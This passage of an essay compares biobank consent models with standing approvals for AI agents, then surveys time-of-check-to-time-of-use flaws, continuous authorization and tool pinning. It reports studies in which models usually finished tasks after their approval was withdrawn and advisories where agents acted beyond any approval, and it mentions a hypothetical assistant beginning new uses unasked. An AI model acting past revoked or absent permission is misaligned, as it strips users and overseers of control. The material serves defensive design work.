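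The biobank would also have to report to donors regularly, perhaps once a year, on recent results, newly approved studies and future plans. Many biobanks already do something similar voluntarily. Mikkelsen and colleagues would write it into the consent form, so that consent is valid only while the reports continue. They prefer a fixed schedule to notices about "important" changes, because someone would have to decide what counts as important, and donors disagree about that. Unlike a request for consent, a report doesn't need an answer, so donors who aren't interested can ignore it without losing anything.

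Their proposal has drawbacks, as they acknowledge. A precise form will block some valuable studies that nobody thought to include, and it will block more of them as science advances. Reviewers will sometimes approve a study that a particular donor would have refused. Still, the proposal deals with most of the 25-year-old's difficulty, since she would hear from the biobank every year and remember that she could leave.

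### Testing an agent's standing approval

Defenders of broad consent set similar conditions for it. Hansson and colleagues require safe handling of personal information, a right to withdraw, and an ethics board's approval for new studies and for changes to a biobank's legal or ethical authority. The Ethics Blog (2015) reports that a workshop organised by the US National Institutes of Health endorsed broad consent if it came with oversight of future research and, as far as possible, continuing communication with donors. These conditions rest on the assumption that a donor has little to lose. Standing approval for an AI agent would therefore need independent review of new uses, a right to withdraw that works in practice, and low risk.

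Some defenders of broad consent object to making low risk a condition. In his *BMJ* letter *Broad consent is informed consent*, Sheehan (2011) calls the appeal to low risk unproductive, because people who agree on the size of a risk can still weigh it differently, and some care much more than others about controlling their information. *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent*, which discusses miniature organs grown from donated cells, also rejects the idea that low risk and high benefit excuse biobanks from respecting donors' authentic choices.

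Even if the condition is sound, many agents don't meet it. The calendar assistant's `read_calendar` tool looks fairly safe on its own, but combined with `mail_report` it can send a client's name to the wrong person. Mikkelsen and colleagues' argument about risk also applies poorly to agents. A donor's risk stays roughly the same across studies because it comes mostly from the biobank, whereas a user's risk can change sharply from one feature to the next. For example, a tool that sends drafts can do much more damage than one that only saves them. The worker wouldn't learn of that difference from a general description of the vendor's security. The condition is easier to meet if something outside the agent limits what it can affect, as an effect ceiling would.

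Most agents have no independent reviewer comparable to the ethics board. The company that builds a new feature usually decides whether to release it, and benefits if people use it. Tool marketplaces may screen what they list, but Anthropic warns users of its own directory that it can't verify that tools won't change. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews individual actions, but mainly for danger. Mikkelsen and colleagues want a check on whether the new use fits what this group of people agreed to. A report sent to an outside address might be harmless and still fall outside that agreement.

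In a workplace, the department that approves software could do some of this, though a person using an agent at home has no such department. The department is independent of the vendor and can block a tool until someone has read about the update. But it isn't independent of the employer, who may want a calendar assistant that reveals more about staff.

Hansson and colleagues require that a board approve changes in a biobank's authority. Similar changes can also affect an AI agent. A tool's server might get a new owner, or a vendor might replace the user with a model as the reviewer of actions. Such changes can alter who decides about the next feature without altering any existing one. If the user consented to a system of governance, these changes matter most, yet the saved rule doesn't detect them.

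In principle, consent is easier to withdraw from an agent than from a research institution. A user can delete a saved rule in seconds, while a donor has to write to the institution and may only be able to stop future uses. But Hofmann recognises that withdrawal is largely illusory for people who lack the information to decide when to use it. The worker may not remember the rule, or may not know that the assistant has begun attaching files. There may also be too little time to withdraw. Researchers must apply and pass a review before using anyone's sample in a new study, which leaves time to tell the donors. An agent can use a new feature minutes after the update, so the report may be in a stranger's inbox by the time the worker hears of the change.

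### Where the comparison fails

Before using a blood sample, a researcher must request it, describe a purpose and get approval, so each new use comes with an application that someone can read. The calendar assistant can begin a new use by itself, without a proposal, as it did when it stored a procedure for attaching documents. A review based only on proposals would miss that use, so an agent's reviewer would have to look at what the agent does as well as what the vendor announces.

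The two cases also differ in who benefits. Donors mostly help future patients, and much of the argument for limiting their choices depends on this. Refusals can bias a study of half a million people and harm patients who had no say. If the worker refuses a new mail feature, the vendor may lose some usage, but the refusal doesn't bias a study. The worker loses the convenience and can judge whether it was worth having.

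Sheehan and colleagues defend donors' limited authority by contrasting research with a sandwich shop. More choice does seem better in the shop, they say, because customers are the authority on their own lunch. Research is different, they say, because it has its own aims and pursuing them takes expertise. A personal assistant is much closer to the sandwich shop, so for agents the contrast supports the user's authority. The assistant's purpose is to do what its user wants, and the vendor has no special expertise in whether this worker wants to read reports before they go out. The vendor does know more about security, so it has a better claim to decide which version of a library to install than to decide who gets the mail.

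Manson draws a related distinction between permitting and commanding. Someone who lends a camera can later forbid the borrower to use it in the rain, but can't order him to take pictures. Similarly, a donor can restrict how a biobank uses her sample but can't insist that it study a disease she cares about, because the biobank doesn't work for her. An employer can tell staff what to work on. Manson accepts that donors have a moral right to control the use of their samples and argues that broad consent is compatible with that right. Surveys suggest that many donors want continuing control, but he points out that wanting it doesn't entitle them to it. An agent's user has a stronger claim than a donor, because the user directs the agent's work as well as permitting it. A vendor that decides on new uses without asking therefore takes over part of the user's role.

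Direct benefit can also count in favour of a broad approval. The worker uses the assistant every week and may notice a bad report, while donors never see what happens to their blood. The worker can also decide that the time saved is worth a risk. This makes it reasonable to give a personal agent fairly wide freedom in matters that the user will see and can reverse, but it gives little support for doing so where the user won't see the result or where the harm falls on a client whose name was in the calendar.

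### What an informed broad approval would contain

Consent to unknown future uses can be informed if the person knows the kinds of use they are allowing, who will choose among them, and how to find out and object. "Use whatever features the tool gets later" contains none of this. A fuller approval for the calendar assistant might look like this:

| Part | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Read work appointments, write a weekly report, and mail it to colleagues |
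| Exclusions | No addresses outside the company, no medical or family appointments, no salary files |
| Power to make changes | The vendor may replace the model, and the operator may update the tool, within the purpose and exclusions; a new owner of either company must ask again |
| Review | The employer's software team checks each new feature against these terms before the assistant can use it, and samples what the assistant has sent |
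| Information | The user gets a monthly list of reports, recipients and changes; the approval lapses if the list stops |
| Withdrawal | One control stops all further mail, and the approval ends after a year in any case |
| Broken terms | The vendor tells the user, turns the feature off, and takes responsibility for putting things right |

The last row follows Hofmann's suggestion that an authorisation should settle responsibility in advance. He thinks this may be especially useful for AI, since technical explanations of a system tend to help experts more than the people who have to agree to its use. The worker can understand who must act when a report goes to the wrong person without understanding the model.

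These terms would permit an ordinary model replacement and attachments other than salary files, and they would forbid mail to strangers. They wouldn't settle whether the assistant may send a report that nobody has read, because "mail it to colleagues" has the same ambiguity as the original tool description. Whoever writes the terms has to think of that question, and they will miss others like it. Biobank reviewers are supposed to notice such gaps and can refer doubtful cases back to the donors. Where an agent has no reviewer, the software has to refer those cases to the user directly. Without either, the vendor or the agent decides how far the approval extends, so an approval worded as broad consent is in practice close to blanket consent.

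## Consent that is renewed, adjusted or withdrawn over time

Under dynamic consent, a biobank can ask donors new questions long after they sign the first form. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a personal online account where a donor can see what researchers are doing with her sample, change her consent choices, answer surveys and join new studies. Depending on which options the biobank offers, she can give broad consent, decide study by study, or set different rules for different kinds of research.

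She also chooses how the biobank contacts her, how often and about what. It might text her about every new study, post her a newsletter, or leave her alone for a year. If someone proposes research outside her original consent, the biobank can ask her directly instead of having an ethics committee decide for her. Kaye and colleagues also want her choices to reach whoever receives her data, so they propose "sticky policies", machine-readable terms that stay attached to the data when it is shared.

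Few biobanks offer donors this much choice. In *Data in question*, a 2019 survey of European biobank professionals, about 60% of respondents said their biobank's consent covered many projects, with no need to ask donors again. Only 9.5% said donors could choose what to be involved in.

### The dispute over dynamic consent

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, examine six reasons supporters give for preferring dynamic consent: it respects autonomy, informs people better, engages them more, gives them more control, makes research more socially robust, and gives donors something in return.

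Steinsbekk and colleagues argue that donors can exercise autonomy by consenting to a framework. They also point out that giving people more information doesn't in itself make their consent more informed, and a stream of notices can make the important ones harder to pick out. Engagement may suffer too, because people who are asked repeatedly tend to stop paying attention. The extra choices might also add little control, since many would be between studies that differ only in minor details.

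Steinsbekk and colleagues also object that dynamic consent individualises ethical review, which counts against the claim about social robustness. An ethics committee considers whether a study is acceptable for everyone it might affect, while a donor who clicks "no" removes only one sample. Their other main worry is the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for treatment meant to help them. This worry applies particularly to reciprocity, since a biobank that keeps sending donors news and results may encourage the mistake. They still think broad consent could borrow some of dynamic consent's communication methods.

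Pär Segerdahl wrote on the Ethics Blog in 2013 that, under dynamic consent, researchers could come and go while hundreds of thousands of donors spent the rest of their lives as "ethical gate-keepers". Kaye and colleagues reject this picture, because a donor can still give broad consent and switch off the updates, or take a break if her illness gets worse. This is a good answer to Segerdahl's complaint, since nobody has to act as a gatekeeper. But it makes dynamic consent look less like a rival to broad consent and more like software for managing it.

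Bruns and Winkler (2024), in an article also titled *Dynamic consent*, build their criticism on this ambiguity. They object to the view that researchers should, in principle, ask donors about every study, but not to the software. They argue that if broad consent were too uninformed to be valid, a biobank would have to refuse it even from donors who wanted to give it. They cite a survey of German cancer patients in which most participants preferred broad consent and study-specific consent was the least accepted model. Donors who want more information don't necessarily need more requests, since broad consent can come with regular reports and a right to withdraw.

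Bruns and Winkler argue that respect for autonomy doesn't require researchers to act on every choice a donor makes. This is their answer to supporters of dynamic consent who might say that donors need control as well as information. In their example, Melvin allows study A to use his genetic data but refuses study B. He may have decided on a whim, pressed "Reject" by accident, or been put off, without realising it, by the woman's name at the head of study B. They argue that dynamic consent treats choices like these the same as considered ones.

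The argument about information seems stronger than the one about Melvin. If someone refuses to lend a camera for a silly reason, nobody may take it anyway. Bruns and Winkler acknowledge that the problem affects informed consent in general. Melvin's case may show that a biobank needn't offer him a choice between studies, but it's harder to see how the biobank could justify offering the choice and then ignoring his answer. Silly reasons matter even less for an agent's user, because the agent is supposed to do what the user wants. Accidental clicks do matter, but pressing "Approve" by mistake is worse than pressing "Reject", because it may send a report to a stranger rather than just delay it.

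No philosopher seems to have answered Bruns and Winkler directly. Since they published, their opponents' best evidence has come from working platforms, where people have made real choices about their own data.

### Choosing in advance when to be asked

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose meta consent, in which people decide beforehand how and when they want to be asked for consent. One donor might give blanket consent to publicly funded research in her own country, want to be asked again whenever research involves her genome, and refuse all commercial use. Another might not want to be asked at all. Ploug and Holm argue that a single procedure can't suit everyone because people differ in their interests and in how much they trust researchers.

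Manson, in *The biobank consent debate* (2019), denies that biobanks owe donors meta consent, which lets each donor choose how to be asked for consent. People also have different preferences about tax, he says, but nobody would set tax rates by letting each person pick their own. Meta consent is also likely to be expensive. Even if most donors choose broad consent, the biobank must be able to ask any of them about any study, since they can change their minds. It must keep track of each person's settings and avoid contacting those who wanted to be left alone. If 30,000 donors ask for specific requests, the biobank also needs all of them to reply.

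Ploug and Holm also appeal to autonomy, and Manson responds with the camera example again. The camera's owner can insist that the borrower call before using it in the rain. A borrower who accepts that condition and then breaks it wrongs the owner, but someone who dislikes the condition can borrow another person's camera without wronging the owner. Similarly, a biobank can offer only broad consent, provided that broad consent is ethically adequate, and anyone who dislikes the terms can decline to take part. Manson accepts that biobanks may have practical reasons to offer more choice, such as recruitment and public trust.

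His argument from cost is much weaker for agents. Claude Code already stores allow, ask and deny rules for each user, so the vendor wouldn't need a new office to administer them. The take-it-or-leave-it argument is stronger, since a vendor doesn't wrong people by selling an assistant with few settings, but it assumes that people can leave. The office worker's employer may have chosen the assistant, and it may hold months of stored routines. And if the vendor does offer a setting such as "ask me before sending to anyone new", it has accepted the same kind of condition as the owner's about the rain.

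For the calendar assistant, the worker's advance choices might look like this:

| Change | What the worker wants | If the worker doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | A notice afterwards | The reports continue |
| The mail tool can reach new kinds of recipient | A question first | Reports go only to colleagues |
| The assistant wants to attach files | One question for each kind of file | The report goes without the file |
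| The assistant wants to send without review | A question first | It saves a draft |
| Another company takes over the mail tool | A question first | The assistant stops using the tool |
| Anything not on this list | A question first | The assistant does only what it did before |

The last row is the most important because the worker can't list changes that nobody has thought of. Someone also has to decide which row a change belongs in. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* raises the same problem for researchers: how different must a new use be before it needs new consent, and who decides? If the vendor decides, it can describe a new kind of recipient as a minor improvement to delivery.

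The row about a new company covers a concern that a list of triggers limited to new features would miss. Research volunteers cared a great deal about who would use their DNA. In the British survey that *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers* reports, 58% would let the same researcher use it again for the same disease without contacting them. The figure fell to 44% if that researcher studied a different disease, and to 31% if a different investigator studied the original one.

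Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path. The user would not have to fill in a table, but the expectations would come from the agent's own record of past behaviour. Jenkins and colleagues leave open how large a departure should prompt a question.

### How people use these choices

*Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,212 people who had genetic screening through an Australian project for couples. Participants could answer ten detailed questions about future research, and 23.5% did. The rest gave broad consent on another page.

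Of the people who used the main website and left the questions blank, 91% never opened the page, so we can't conclude that three-quarters of participants weighed the options and preferred broad consent. Some participants used a different system that led them to the questions during enrolment, and 75 of those 86 people answered. All 132 people in a pilot where staff sat with them also answered. These groups were small, and neither was a random sample, but the gap is very large. An agent whose triggers are buried in a settings menu will probably end up with broad approval from most of its users, whatever they would have said if asked.

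Those who did answer made distinctions that one broad consent would not record. About 78% would share their samples and data with universities, but only 34% with commercial organisations. Nearly 58% wanted to be told every time someone shared their information. Haas and colleagues conclude that research programmes should support flexible consent, including specific and dynamic consent. Their figures support offering the choice, but don't rebut Bruns and Winkler's claim that some choices deserve less respect than others.

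Only 6.7% of website users who had made choices changed any of them, and about three-fifths of the changes came within an hour of the first answer. Later changes clustered after messages that concerned the participants directly. In the week after receiving their screening results, 42 people revised their choices, and another 43 did so after an email warned them that the website would close. A widely reported data breach at a telecommunications company had no visible effect.

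*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern over a longer period in an Italian project. CHRIS recruited 13,393 adults in one Alpine district. To join, they had to accept the study's basic terms, including storage of their samples and data. They could choose, and later change, whether researchers shared their data, whether the study contacted them again, which results they received, and what happened to their samples after death. Few changed anything in the first phase, although participants said they valued the option.

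In 2018, CHRIS began studies that recalled participants because of their particular genes, and its old question about returning results no longer fitted. The researchers asked participants what they wanted and wrote a more detailed question for the next phase. Participants could not have fixed this by changing their answers on a settings page, because the question itself was out of date. Similarly, a worker who once chose "drafts" or "send" can't use those options to respond to a new feature that sends reports only to people who attended the meeting, so someone has to notice that the old options no longer cover what the assistant does.

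### What happened when researchers asked again

From 2008, the US National Institutes of Health required researchers it funded to put certain genetic data into a shared database. The consent forms for many existing studies didn't mention this. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* (Cote, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers went back to the participants in three finished lung cancer studies, some of whom had heard nothing for ten years. The researchers posted a letter with a consent form, waited a month, and then telephoned at different times of day for two to three months.

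Of the original 2,471 participants, 627 had died and 11 had said they didn't want further contact. The team tried to reach the other 1,833. It also reported the results of an earlier study, Ludman and colleagues' *Glad You Asked* (2010). *Glad You Asked* had put the same question to people in a study of ageing and dementia while that study was still in regular touch with them.

| Outcome | Cote and colleagues | Ludman and colleagues |
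|---|---|---|
| People to ask | 1,833 | 1,340 |
| Agreed | 775 (42.3%) | 1,159 (86%) |
| Refused | 98 (5.3%) | 152 (11%) |
| Could not be found | 678 (37.0%) | Not given |
| Said they would return the form but didn't | 252 (13.7%) | Not given |
| Too ill to answer | 30 (1.6%) | Not given |

Among people who gave a definite answer, the refusal rate was almost the same in the two groups, at 11.3% and 11.6%. The lung cancer participants look much less willing overall because more than half of them gave no usable answer, against about 2% in the study that had stayed in touch with its participants. Men, younger people and Black participants were harder to reach, but once reached they were about as likely to agree as anyone else.

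Asking was also slow. In a sample of call logs, the interviewers made 8.6 calls for each consent they obtained, and Cote and colleagues put the cost at about $48 per person. In nearly half of the logs that recorded a conversation, the participant had forgotten taking part in the original study.

A vendor can usually reach an agent's user at almost no cost, since the user opens the software every week. Vendors therefore mostly lack the biobanks' best excuse for not asking. The 11% who refused are a reason to ask, because nothing in their original consent distinguished them from the others. Frequent requests can still take up a considerable amount of the user's attention.

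### When nobody answers

Cote and colleagues did not count silence as agreement. The database excluded 252 people who had promised by telephone to return the form but had not done so. The researchers thought some of these might be "soft" refusals from people who didn't want to say no to an interviewer. Others had lost the form or forgotten about it. However, the university's ethics board allowed the team to share de-identified data from the 627 participants who had died and so had no chance to object.

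In the Australian project, some people opened the page of detailed questions and left without choosing anything. The software recorded "Unsure", but the broad consent they had given elsewhere still applied. In both this project and the lung cancer project, a living person who didn't answer stayed with what they had already agreed to. The outcomes differed because only the Australians had already agreed to sharing.

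This is a sensible default for agents. If the worker ignores a question about attaching salary files, the assistant should keep mailing reports without them. The silence is no reason to cancel the old approval, and it is very weak evidence that the worker approves the attachments, since they may be on holiday. An operator's update may also remove the old version of a tool before the worker replies, a problem biobanks rarely face because a frozen sample stays the same while the donor decides. If the updated mail tool can no longer limit recipients to colleagues, and nothing else can impose that limit, the assistant has to stop using the tool until the worker replies.

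Some ethicists would let researchers rely more on people's silence. Solberg and Eikemo, in *Passive consent for passive participation?*, argue for wider use of passive consent in certain kinds of health research. Bruns and Winkler favour an opt-out system, in which researchers may use health data unless a person refuses. They compare it with organ donation, where the benefit to others makes it reasonable to expect people who object to speak up. Even in research, many participants dislike such arrangements. Of the people Ludman and colleagues asked about alternatives, 40% found an opt-out unacceptable, and 67% said the same of notification alone.

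The argument from public benefit doesn't apply to a message such as "We will start sending your reports automatically unless you object by Friday." Nobody's health depends on whether this worker checks a report before it goes out, so the worker has no duty to watch for the vendor's messages. But the worker could decide in advance that silence counts as a yes in some cases, such as letting an unanswered draft go to the team after two days. The permission then comes from that earlier decision, and the worker knows what will happen if they don't answer.

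### Withdrawing permission

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on research ethics, gives research participants the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. Kaye and colleagues observe that, in practice, biobanks often let donors withdraw only from everything at once. A donor who objects to one kind of study must either accept it or withdraw her sample from all the others too. Kaye and colleagues argue that finer choices would respect her wishes and might also keep her in the biobank. An assistant should likewise let the worker stop it from mailing reports while still allowing it to read the calendar. Otherwise, the worker may put up with unwanted mail to keep the assistant's other functions.

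A user who withdraws permission may want to stop new actions, halt work already under way, or get information back. Deleting a saved rule reliably does only the first, and only for the agent that reads that rule. Suppose the worker has asked the assistant to arrange a client dinner. The assistant gives the booking to a second agent, which sends the client's name and dietary needs to a restaurant, learns that it is full, and tries another. If the worker now revokes permission, the assistant stops, but the second agent may still be following its earlier instruction. The first restaurant also has the client's details. Jenkins and colleagues describe both problems, and warn that without a clearly defined scope, consent can spread indefinitely from one agent or service to the next.

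To halt the second agent, the assistant would need a record of which agents it had involved and a way to send each of them a cancellation. Those agents would need the same for any agents they had involved in turn. If one supplier in the chain keeps no such record, the cancellation may not reach the agents further along. Giving each agent a permission that expires after a few minutes would limit the damage, because an agent that missed the cancellation would soon have to ask for permission again.

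Information is harder to take back once it has been shared. Under the sticky policies that Kaye and colleagues propose, the client's details could carry an instruction to delete them once the booking fails, but this works only if the restaurant's software reads and follows such instructions. Research biobanks can require laboratories to comply as a condition of access. An assistant that books tables has much less power over the businesses it contacts, so it makes more sense to send the client's details only after a restaurant confirms it has a table.

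A withdrawal can fail because of timing, even when every agent would honour it. If the second agent checks the worker's permission when it accepts the job at 9:00, and the worker revokes it at 9:05, the agent will still book the table at 9:10 unless it checks again.

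## The gap between a check and the act that relies on it

An agent that checks the worker's permission at 9:00 and books the table at 9:10 has a flaw that security researchers described in the 1970s. They call it "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws, defines it as checking the state of something before using it when that state can change in between and invalidate the check. One database links 1,412 recorded vulnerabilities to the entry.

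Relying on an old approval after an agent has changed looks like the same flaw, except that the gap lasts months instead of milliseconds. If the two problems are similar enough, the fixes that security engineers have developed might also work for approvals.

### A name that comes to mean another file

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, describe the classic case. Some programs on the Unix operating system run with an administrator's full powers even when an ordinary user starts them. Before such a program writes to a file that the user names, it checks whether the user may write to that file. If so, it opens the file by name, which makes the system look the name up again. If the name now points to another file, such as the system's password file, the program writes to that file without having checked it.

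The gap is dangerous only if someone untrusted can change what the name refers to while the program relies on it. If only trusted people can alter the folder, the gap does no harm. Likewise, a saved rule that names the calendar assistant's mail tool is only as trustworthy as whoever controls what that name refers to.

### How far rechecking can close the gap

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that rechecking permission after opening a file, however many times, is not certain to close the gap under three assumptions: the program can check permission only by name, no single operation both checks a file and takes hold of it, and the attacker can always act in time. The attacker can then make the name point to a permitted file during every check and to a forbidden file the rest of the time, so every check passes. Dean and Hu note that the proof also applies to things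 other than files.

Extra checks might still improve the odds. Dean and Hu proposed repeating the check and the opening *k* more times, and confirming each time that the program had opened the same file. An attacker then has to win at least 2*k* + 1 races against the program. If each race is independent and the attacker wins it with probability *p*, the attack's chance of success is about *p* to the power 2*k* + 1. If *p* is one in ten, three extra rounds reduce that chance to one in ten million.

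This calculation assumes that chance partly decides each race. Dean and Hu warned that an attacker who could synchronise with the program might win nearly every race, and they suggested random delays to prevent this. In a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues broke both this defence, with very high probability, and a stronger randomised version. They concluded that privileged programs must never use this kind of check.

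### Four remedies and their counterparts for approvals

One way to narrow the gap is to bind the check to the object being checked. Unix can give a program a file descriptor, a reference that stays attached to a file even if the file's name later points elsewhere. A program that uses the descriptor for both the check and the act can't end up with a different file. Pinning similarly ties a user's approval to an exact version of a tool. Neither method guarantees that the file or tool stays the same, because someone can rewrite the contents of an open file, and an operator can rewrite the code behind an unchanged tool definition.

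One way to close the gap is to make the check and the use a single step. Dean and Hu suggest changing Unix so that one request checks whether the user may open a file and, if so, opens it. "Allow once" comes close if the worker's click releases exactly the call on the screen, with the same recipient and text. A gap remains while the worker reads the prompt, since a meeting mentioned in the report may be cancelled before the worker answers.

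Dean and Hu's proof also applies if the assistant asks the worker again just before a report goes out. If the question mentions only `mail_report`, the worker approves only that name, however many times it answers.

Permissions can be set to expire. A system can issue one that lasts a few minutes or works only once, and a user's approval can cover a single session or end after a year. Expiry doesn't detect changes, but it limits how long an unnoticed change can do damage. It also makes users renew approvals even when nothing has changed.

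### Permission that continues during use

In all four remedies, the system decides whether to permit an action before it begins. In usage control (UCON), a model that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published in 2004, the system keeps checking whether the action is permitted while it is under way. A hospital system might let a doctor read a patient's record only while she is treating that patient, and close the record when the treatment ends, even if she is still reading it.

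*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) identifies three ideas that UCON added. Obligations are actions someone must take to keep access, such as accepting terms. Mutability means that the facts behind a decision can change, sometimes because of the use itself, as when each message uses up part of a daily quota. Continuity means that the system keeps deciding whether to allow access while the access is in use.

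Dynamic consent is the nearest counterpart, since it also keeps a permission open to revision. The worker's approval might hold only while they belong to the team that receives the reports. If they change teams while the assistant is writing a report, it should drop the report. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends UCON to determine how much freedom to act an agent should still have under present conditions. The agent might keep only some of its freedom. For example, the assistant might lose the power to send reports but keep the power to draft them.

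*Access Control for Agentic AI* points out that UCON was not designed for software that chooses its own operations, or for effects in other people's systems, such as a report already in someone's inbox.

### The same gap in AI agents

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws in agents built on language models. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools, and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and did not involve planted instructions. They reviewed these by hand and judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between calls. For instance, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar, then book it after someone else has taken it.

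They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

| Defence | How it works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Rewords the user's request to discourage plans with a risky gap | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
| State integrity monitoring | Stops the agent and alerts the user when it is about to make a risky pair of calls | Caught 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the agent's plans |
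| Tool fusing | Merges a risky pair of calls into one | Cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
| All three together | | Runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank by 95% |

Tool fusing worked well because it removed the model's reasoning step between the two calls. Finding the risky pairs was much harder. The monitor had GPT-4o judge the tool descriptions without the user's request, and a description can't show whether this user's task depends on the calendar staying the same. Fusing also can't help when a person has to read something between the two steps.

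GPT-4o is an old model, and few researchers followed up at first. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on the problem. In the other paper, *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. An agent told to pay no more than $600 for a ticket might decide to buy one at $500, then press the button after the price has risen to $700.

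All ten agents failed some of the 14 test cases, and seven failed every one. The other three withstood changes in a page's layout because they found a button by its identity in the page's code rather than by its position on the screen. This remedy, binding to the object, did not protect them when the right button stayed in place but the price changed or a login code expired.

Jiang and colleagues then had one of the agents check for changes immediately before each action. This blocked the failure in all 14 cases, over ten runs each, and added less than 0.05 seconds per action. The gap between the check and the action was about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. Telling the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

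*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied approvals that someone withdraws while an agent is working. Without a notice, all five models usually finished the task anyway, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the withdrawal. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models, but fewer by the other two. In a set of coding tasks, a publishing service that checked only whether the code and its destination were unchanged let through all twelve releases whose approval had been revoked. A service that checked the approval in the same step as the release let through none.

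Such a service has to check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose an owner approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner approves a change to that version but then revokes the second approval. If the software checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether the owner approved version 8, both checks pass, although no live approval covers version 8.

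Checking an approval and acting on it in a single step is also hard when one company stores the approval and another carries out the action, as with the restaurant booking. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a short-lived permission for one exact action, which the other company's service uses up as it acts.

### Where the analogy holds

The comparison fits best when an approved name comes to refer to something else. In the calendar assistant's saved rule, `mcp__office__mail_report` works much like a file name. The worker approved a tool that rejected outside addresses, and the name now refers to one that accepts them. The rule can permit the wrong thing even if nobody planned this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that approvals stored by long-lived agents can remain usable after the context that justified them has changed.

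The analogy doesn't cover every unwanted action taken under an old approval, or even most of those on record. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories from three agent products. In five, an approval survived a change in the facts it depended on, such as a rewritten script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the agent did. Seventeen advisories can't show how common each problem is, but a system that checks only for changes would have missed twelve of them. It would also miss the calendar assistant's move from saving drafts to sending mail.

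### When a change matters

Security engineers usually begin by asking whether something has changed. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, show why that is too crude even for software. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund for a defective item, under a limit of £100, and waits for approval. Several things might happen in the meantime:

| Change during the wait | What should happen to the refund |
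|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | It goes ahead with the new name |
| The limit falls to £90 | It goes ahead |
| The shop finds that the item was not defective | The agent reconsiders |
| The limit falls to £50 | The system blocks it |
| Another worker pays the refund first | The system blocks it |

A simple version check treats all five changes alike. Lyu and colleagues' system instead records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks those that a change affects. In 210,000 runs of 15 test cases, their system always gave the result the developers had specified, while a version check made the agent start again after all 84,000 harmless changes. But the developers wrote the conditions themselves, so the test doesn't show that software can work out which conditions matter.

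Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared two checks on a real database. A version check blocked 80% of harmless changes, while a check of stated conditions blocked none. Both blocked every dangerous action that the conditions covered. When the researchers added five dangers that the conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval, the check of stated conditions missed all five and the version check caught three.

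Designers of software that consults users about changes face the same choice. If the software asks about every change, most of its questions may be needless, but if it asks only when a listed condition fails, it will miss whatever nobody listed, such as the worker's unspoken expectation of reading each draft.

The shop's refund policy determines whether a limit of £90 still allows the payment. Consent is harder to check, because a replacement model matters only if the worker made the approval conditional on the old one, and comparing the two versions can't show whether the worker did.

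### What a machine can recheck

The remedies also assume that checks are fast. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, checking stated conditions typically took about a fifth of a millisecond. Software can therefore repeat the check before every action, but a person could not answer questions at that rate.

A program that rechecks a file looks up an existing rule, whereas asking the worker again lets them grant or withhold a new permission.

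Software can therefore check whether the terms the worker approved still hold, but not whether the worker would approve them now. Before each report, it can confirm that the recipient is still a colleague, that the approval is still live and that the tool is the version the worker approved. It should take these facts from its own records, because agents can get them wrong. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number that the model supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change. None did when the software used the number it had recorded. If one of the worker's terms no longer holds, the software can stop the report, but only the worker can agree to new terms.

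Sometimes the change is in the person's life, and the system has no record of it. For the biobank donor who agreed at 25, every automatic check would still pass ten years later. Of the four remedies, only an expiry date would eventually prompt someone to ask whether she still agrees, without relying on anyone to notice the change or ask her every time.

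## When a changed tool needs a new approval

When the operator of an approved tool publishes an update, the client can compare the new definition with the old one. It then has to decide whether the stored approval still counts, and it could follow any of four rules:

| Rule | When the user has to approve the tool again |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | Never |
| Pinning | After any change to the definition |
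| Compatibility | When the update breaks calls that used to work |
| Widening | When the update lets the agent do something it couldn't do before |

Browsers already require a new approval when an extension's permissions widen, as Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee point out in *SchemaCaps* (2026). If an update adds a permission, such as access to the browsing history, the browser disables the extension until the user approves the change. A bug fix installs without a new approval.

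An extension's list of permissions is reliable because the browser enforces it. An extension that never declared access to browsing history can't read it. MCP tools have no such list, so the client has to infer from a tool's definition whether the tool has gained any new capabilities.

### Pinning and signed definitions

To pin a tool, the client stores a hash of the tool's definition. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the definition changes. When the server next sends the definition, the client computes the hash again and, if it differs from the stored one, asks the user for a new approval.

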